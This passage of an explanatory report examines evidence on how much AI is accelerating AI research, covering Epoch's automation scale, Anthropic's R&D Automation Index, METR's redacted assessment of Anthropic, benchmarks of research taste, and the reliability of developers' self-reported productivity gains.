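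Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. At the top of that range, developers had about 2.2 times as much coding activity per release as without AI (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Each release may contain more work, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Developers may also spend the time they save on testing, deciding what to build and waiting for approval, because faster coding doesn't shorten these steps. The flat downloads suggest that users had little interest in the additional software, though downloads can also take time to rise. A manager who treated the 180% as a productivity gain would overestimate how much more software the team would release.

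### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Code is only part of AI research, so Epoch AI made a list of everything else that researchers do. Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. But its tasks are very broad. One task listed for computer research scientists is to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

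Epoch based its list of tasks on published work and brainstorming, and divided it into six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve users reliable. Epoch split a task whenever it thought AI would automate some parts much sooner than others. It also tried to be more specific about tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI does them.

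The levels on Epoch's automation scale divide the work between AI and people as follows:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
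| AL4 ("leads") | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| AL5 ("autonomous") | The whole task | Little or nothing |

AL4 includes correction by a person, so work counts as reliably unassisted only at AL5. An agent that needs one correction per job and an agent that needs one every ten jobs could both be at AL4, although the second needs far less of a supervisor's attention.

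Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. A fixed list can also go out of date. AI systems that communicate in other ways may never need to write a memo summarising their findings, so a company could automate its research without automating that task. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the work of hundreds of agents.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, applied Epoch's scale to the company's own work. Claude rated internal research and development records against the scale's levels. The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

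The 26% is therefore not the share of research that Claude does alone. People may also have had a lot of help with the other 74%, since much of it could be at AL3.

The index also depends on how much weight each task gets. If Claude led on three kinds of task that made up half of all recorded work but used to take only 15% of researchers' time, the share would be 50% when weighted by recorded work and 15% when weighted by the time researchers used to spend.

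Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A lenient model judge could rate work AL4 that a researcher would rate AL3, particularly if the records omit what people did away from their computers. Switching to a newer judge model partway through the series could also create an apparent improvement. Having researchers rate a random sample of the same records would show how large these errors are.

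thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Either date would apply only to work that Claude leads under supervision. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so there is no trend in fully autonomous work to extend.

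### OpenAI's agent-workdays and tokens

OpenAI doesn't report agents' share of combined human and agent hours, but it can be calculated from the company's count of agent-workdays. In mid-August 2026, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so agents accounted for 76% of the combined hours. In October, there were 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. Assuming a five-day week, that is about eight for each human workday, or 89% of the combined hours.

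These percentages look similar to Google's and Anthropic's shares of code, but they measure labour rather than results, and they include failed experiments and discarded attempts.

OpenAI also breaks down its agents' output by type of work, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. High-level planning makes up a minimal share, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities.

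An activity can account for a small share of tokens and still contribute a lot. If one agent writes 300 words recommending that a team abandon a project, and another writes 30,000 words of code for an experiment nobody needed, planning makes up about 1% of their combined output, even if it was the only useful part. The token breakdown shows what researchers use agents for, but not whether the plans were good or whether anyone followed them.

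### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any increase came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

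Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

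METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code volumes, spending on agents, and internal documents about autonomous research contributions. According to thezvi, METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed about measuring the acceleration. They probably helped METR understand the data better, but this also meant relying on the company under investigation to explain its own numbers.

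*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

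### The estimate of doubled progress

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR got its ratio of 1.9 by comparing how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, according to METR, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

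A ratio like this can be too high because recent growth is overestimated or earlier growth is underestimated. Suppose the index appears to have risen 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If the real earlier rate was 13.5 points, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold, even though the recent rate is correct.

METR got the same ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Across different choices of analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

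Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it documented Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models are the best evidence of the current pace, but only Anthropic and the evaluators it gives access to can test them, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

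AECI covers tasks whose results a program or language model can grade. METR says this may make its estimate too high, because progress on messier work may be slower. It says the estimate may also be too low, because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

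The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate. Without that contribution, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for METR's wider range, assuming that the contributions of each cause add together.

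| Current pace compared with before | Pace without AI's contribution to the increase | Factor due to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 |

These factors leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, because the old rate includes it.

They are also much smaller than the gains that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. METR treated those self-reports as very weak evidence. A researcher who codes several times faster may still have to wait for computing time, and several researchers may use their extra speed to explore the same idea.

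METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. If that is right, stronger models could speed up research further. But METR isn't confident in this view, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Redactions and disagreements

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe some of what was removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

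The redactions also affect how to interpret the 1.9 figure. In thezvi's reading, METR implies that the benchmark analysis is only the part of its case it was free to publish, and that the full case is stronger. METR's wording allows for this, but outsiders can't check it. Additional evidence with several plausible interpretations could also make a careful reader less certain.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

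The second reason is serious for anyone worried about rapid progress, but a company would also have a commercial motive to redact the same details. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a second independent group examine the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR's conclusions.

METR's team also disagreed about the estimate. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, attributes it to most of the staff who worked on the project. According to the summary, a large acceleration would be surprising because research tends to give diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so some other inputs would have had to increase remarkably to compensate. thezvi did not find the result surprising, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress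 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR and Anthropic also differed over how to describe the speed-up a few months earlier. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

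The numerical difference is tiny, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure around 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR told the public that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said after reading her colleagues' report that it looked to her as though Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

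### Faster progress with people in control

A company can double its pace of research even if its agents complete no important task without human correction. Suppose a researcher needs 16 hours for an experiment: two to design it, ten to write the code and four to interpret the results. If an agent writes the code instead, and she spends two hours instructing it and correcting it five times, the experiment takes eight hours of her time. She can then run twice as many experiments, as long as she doesn't have to wait for the agent, even though it never finishes the code without her help.

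Suppose instead that the agent does one hour of routine work, such as making charts, and she does the rest herself. Its unassisted success rate on those jobs is 100%, but the experiment still takes her 15 hours, so her research goes only 1.07 times as fast.

METR's findings are closer to the first case, since Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The human role may still be shrinking within the work that agents assist. A researcher who spends two hours on instructions and corrections is doing a different job from one who spends ten hours coding, and will have much less influence over the result if those two hours later shrink to 20 minutes.

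METR did not publish a breakdown of the acceleration, or of AI's part in it, by stage of model training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether agents help about equally at every stage or do nearly all the work at some stages while people do the rest.

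## How judgement and research taste are tested

At AI companies, people still make most of the decisions about what to work on. METR examined four of the companies in February and March 2026 and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets (Kanke 2026, *rTaste*). OpenAI's agents do little high-level planning, and Anthropic says people are ahead of Claude in research taste for now. Several groups now test taste directly, but each test covers only part of it.

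### Five skills without an answer key

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic also includes knowing when an approach is a dead end. Research taste also involves predicting which idea will work, since a good prediction makes it unnecessary to try the alternatives.

Suppose a researcher's new model does badly at long calculations. She may need all five skills to fix it.

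| Skill | Her decision | What a test can use instead of an answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a problem | Is this weakness worth a month's work? | Experts' opinions, or later papers and citations |
| Choosing the next experiment | Inspect the training data first, or retrain at once? | Progress towards a fixed score, or a judge who knows how the project ended |
| Predicting which idea will work | Which of two fixes will help more? | The results of trying both |
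| Recognising a dead end | After three failed fixes, try a fourth or start again? | Experts' review of the whole project |
| Knowing which result to trust | Is a two-point gain in a single run real? | Repeated runs |

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) separates forecasting an outcome from choosing a direction in the middle of a project. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. A researcher may sensibly skip an experiment that she is sure will succeed and run one that she expects to fail, because a failure would rule out a whole line of work.

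Tests of research judgement seldom have an answer key, because a researcher who picks one experiment rarely learns what the others would have shown. Luck can also make a good choice fail or a poor one succeed. The value of a research problem may take years to become clear, and by then it also depends on how well people did the work.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems. It picked out 129 moments at which a researcher chose a direction that set the session back before it got on track again. Models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model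 in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher's step could have been better, so a win rate of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose two equally skilled researchers each suggest a good step half the time, independently of each other, and a judge picks the better step or tosses a coin if they are equally good. The second researcher will win 75% of the time when the first researcher's step is bad, and only 25% of the time when it is good.

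Anthropic therefore ran a check on 127 other moments at which the researcher's step had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If d is the share of moments that are detours, a model that wins at these two rates has an overall win rate of

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

The model would match the researchers, winning 50% of the time, only if they were taking a detour at about 68% of moments (d = 0.30/0.44). That would be surprising for professional researchers at Anthropic. If they took a detour at 25% of moments, the model would win 31% of the time.

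The break-even point is approximate because Anthropic gives the 20% figure for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview won 30% of the strong moments, it would break even when 59% of the moments were detours. Many moments in a real session are also neither detours nor especially strong.

The judge knew what happened after the researcher's step but had to guess what would have happened after the model's. This favours the model at the detours, because its suggestion was never tried and so could not be seen to fail. At the strong moments it favours the researcher, because the judge knows her step succeeded, even though the model's might have worked just as well. Both win rates are therefore probably further from 50% than they should be.

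The judge was also Claude, and it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. In Kanke's study, models from the same company ranked proposed experiments more similarly than models from different companies did. The 20% result shows that the Claude judge didn't prefer Claude every time, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model judges vary a lot from task to task and need checking against people's judgements. It also cites evidence that models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

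The change over time is more informative than either win rate. Every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so the choice of moments can't explain the rise from 51% to 64%. With so few moments, each rate is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. A stronger test would pick moments at random, carry out both suggestions, and have researchers compare the results without knowing the source of each.

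### Choosing experiments to reach a score

Jaffe and Sherburn measure how quickly a series of choices raises a score, so they need no judge. Their eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or person taking the test only describes experiments. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results, so differences in coding skill shouldn't matter much. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time.

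The main measure is a compute multiplier, the processor time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needs. If the expert uses 40 hours of processor time and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

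Final scores relative to the expert's have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because the last hours of a run usually add little to the score. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of her final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the rest. A model that needs 40 hours to reach that 90% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches her final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. An 11% higher final score therefore doubles the multiplier. This makes the three-month doubling a good measure of saved computing time but a poor measure of how much the results have improved.

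The transcripts show that the models' judgement is still weak in places. In their first experiment, the strongest human researchers measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when the code broke. Prompting may explain some of this. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down its predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

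Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined existing ones. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun found much the same with agents' ideas there. But the experts' submissions contained nothing new either: 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined existing ones and 8% modified an existing component. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

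Researchers rarely have an exact score to guide them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts Claude was compared with had been able to see their scores. Every version of the test also supplies the problem, so none measures how well anyone chooses one.

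### Open questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a research question and no score. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers on their own questions as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues had little trust in ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

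The first question was whether changing a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The second required the agent to design an alarm for when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credit.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of 11 colleagues had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents did not.

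The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, thought the agent had picked its traits by hand and made many choices after seeing the results. The main measure was also possibly circular, since the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work. Those signals do fail in his own experience, so the agent had got the experiments right but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

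Both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and never found another. A reviewing subagent rejected every draft and raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although they had been told they were at a dead end and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

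Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Unlike the first agent, which had relied mainly on artificial examples, it found real data to work with, but its paper had many of the same faults.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they read the logs. Their explanation of the failures is therefore less certain than the rejections, which rest on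 specific faults that other experts can check. Anthropic's weak-supervision agents did much better in April, but people had given them a problem whose results could be scored.

### Predicting which idea will work

Prediction is the easiest of the five skills to test, because published papers often report how two ideas performed on the same benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas for testing and 6,000 for training. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the 6,000 pairs and could search older papers picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs.

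Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. Untrained models scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing, but the models may have done a little better than that.

Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 harder pairs about language models. The system got 29 pairs right (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate expert for each topic after the fact would have given 27. Forty-five pairs is a small sample for claiming that a model has better judgement than experts. On unpublished ideas, which the system could not have seen, it scored 63.6%.

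*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter model scored at most 30% before training and 77.1% after training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5, without that training, scored 61.1%. Many of these pairs compare results from different papers, so an idea may have won because its authors used a larger model or tuned it more carefully. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing only ideas from the same paper.

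Models seem to be improving more slowly at forecasting the results of their own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tests. The best models' errors were about halfway between those from assuming that the last score would repeat and the smallest errors that random variation would allow. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

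### Ideas before and after people carry them out

An idea can impress reviewers and still fail when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

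| Average overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings did. This shows that ratings of untested ideas can be badly misleading, and in this study they favored the AI. The study doesn't show that people had better ideas, because the human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

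In October 2026, Kanke tested models much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the agents ranked their proposals and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold the agents had set. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three models judged the results.

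The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment they had written down first was the favourite about as often. Their forecasts were better than assuming an average success rate, though not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals. The agents could produce worthwhile experiments but were not much good at identifying them. No human researchers ranked or judged the proposals in Kanke, so people might not have done any better.

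*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well models choose research problems. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas and 26% at matching the papers they cited. They chose the right topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. The comparison measures agreement with a research community, which isn't quite the same as taste, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly and a fashionable mistake would score well.

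### Whether taste can be trained

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The prediction studies support this, because ordinary training on past results turned poor forecasters into fairly good ones. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation counts whose judgements carried over to later papers and unfamiliar fields. A second model, trained to propose ideas that the first would rate highly, produced ideas with higher predicted impact than those of strong models without this training. However, that result didn't require anyone to carry out the ideas, and the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study also looked good before they were carried out.

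The opposing view is that taste will remain a bottleneck because feedback on it is slow and scarce. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of researchers' time to test 43 ideas, whereas a model learning to fix bugs can get thousands of results from automatic tests in a day. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data.

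Published papers provide a lot of feedback from work already done, but they leave out most failures, and their lessons may go out of date. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 53.7%. They suspect it lacked both the reasoning ability and the recent knowledge of GPT-4.1.

The two views may each be right about different skills. Models can practise choosing experiments and judging results on small projects that finish within days, and they are improving quickly at both. It takes much longer to learn whether a research problem was worth studying, and there is hardly any evidence that models are getting better at choosing problems. Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without this skill, because most progress is incremental.

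Researchers could help settle the matter by freezing a trained forecaster and testing it on ideas published one and two years later. Steady accuracy would suggest that it had learned something general about research, while a fall towards chance would mean that it needed a constant supply of new results. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new generation of models would also help, preferably with human papers mixed in and reviewers not told which were which. If models kept improving on scored tasks while reviewers kept rejecting their open-ended papers, the case for a lasting bottleneck would be much stronger.

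Kanke proposes giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own ideas, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. If the agent consistently got more from the money than the researchers did, in a field too new for its training data to cover, that would be the best evidence yet that research taste can be trained.

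## How far practitioners' testimony counts as evidence

Until somebody runs such an experiment, anyone judging how much research AI can do has to rely partly on what researchers and engineers say about their own work. They notice things that no test covers, such as whether an agent's code is still causing problems a month later. But many of their claims go well beyond what they could have observed.

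### Events, estimates and trends

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee who said they had last written code about five months earlier. The employee is well placed to know what happened, and the company's records of code changes could confirm it. If the same person said that Claude had made them four times as productive, they would be comparing their actual work with what they would have done without AI, which nobody could observe. A prediction that Claude will soon need no supervision would extrapolate from one person's tasks over a few months.

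| Claim | What the speaker can observe | What the speaker has to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I last wrote code five months ago | Their own work | Little, apart from the exact date |
| AI makes me four times as productive | What they produce now | What they would produce without AI |
| Agents will soon need no help | How their own recent tasks went | Other people's tasks, and future models |

Even if the employee accurately reported having stopped writing code, they may still have corrected Claude every day, since telling an agent to redo its work isn't writing code. The employee was talking to colleagues, not customers or investors, which makes exaggeration less likely. But Anthropic picked the quotation, so a reader can't tell whether most of the staff had stopped writing code or only a few.

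A speaker's incentives matter most when nobody can check the claim. Someone who invented the five months would risk being caught, but an honest overestimate of one's own productivity could go unnoticed for years. The incentives needn't be financial. An engineer who has spent a year learning to direct agents would like that year to have been worthwhile, and a well-known critic of AI would be reluctant to say publicly that it works.

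### METR's trial of self-assessment

The main test of whether developers can judge how much AI speeds them up is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%, as restated in METR 2026). For a job that takes an hour without AI, they would have predicted 46 minutes with it and remembered 48, but it would have taken 71.

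The developers in METR's study were understandably wrong about whether AI saved them time, because they did each task only once, with AI or without it, and never saw how long the other way would have taken. METR could find the slowdown only by comparing many tasks. The developers would presumably have been right about events, such as which function the AI wrote.

In the trial, the job took participants about 1.5 times as long as they believed (71 minutes against 48). This factor comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and nobody knows whether it holds for other people or for agents that work alone for an hour. Using it to correct other estimates, which would turn a claimed fourfold gain into 2.7 and a claimed twelvefold gain into eight, is therefore speculative. The trial is better evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down than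 of how large their errors usually are.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

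*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that "AI can finish … in just 2 hours" but that would take 20 hours by hand.

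Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If she withholds those two tasks from a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Newer tools also made it harder to measure working time. Some developers started a second task while an agent worked on the first, and they found it hard to say how many hours each had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

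METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than its first trial had found, but that its second trial was very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. The confidence intervals alone don't support that claim. METR also relied on conversations with participants, a kind of testimony that its first trial had given reason to doubt.

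The developers' refusal to work without AI is also evidence, because it meant giving up pay. It shows that they strongly preferred working with AI, but people may prefer a tool because it makes work less tiring. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

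METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for short, intensive experiments, give everyone the same fixed tasks, or assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but those unwilling to work without AI would be even less likely to join.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59% of their work on average and thought it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They recalled those earlier figures from memory, so the survey shows how much change they perceived rather than comparing measurements taken a year apart.

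More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Anthropic notes that some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check. An engineer who used Claude in 59% of her work and could fully delegate 20% of it would have been involved in about two-thirds of the work that Claude helped with.

The staff also said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, such as building nice-to-have interactive dashboards. If the 50% gain raises a team's output from 100 units to 150, and Claude helps with 59% of the new total, 27% of that assisted work is about 24 units. Nearly half of the gain would then be work the team had previously thought not worth doing.

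Averages don't show that some people reported spending considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work out what it had done. Anthropic could compare the self-reports with one record, the number of changes its engineers merged per day, which rose by 67% when they adopted Claude Code. That roughly matches the reported 50% gain in output, though the count also includes optional work.

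Anthropic knew about METR's trial and argued that its own staff might be better at choosing what to delegate. The trial's developers were slow on large, familiar projects with a lot of unwritten context, which Anthropic's engineers tend to keep for themselves. This may be true, but METR's developers were allowed, not required, to use AI, and they still lost time and misjudged how much.

Later surveys at the company produced much higher estimates.

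| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times, on average |
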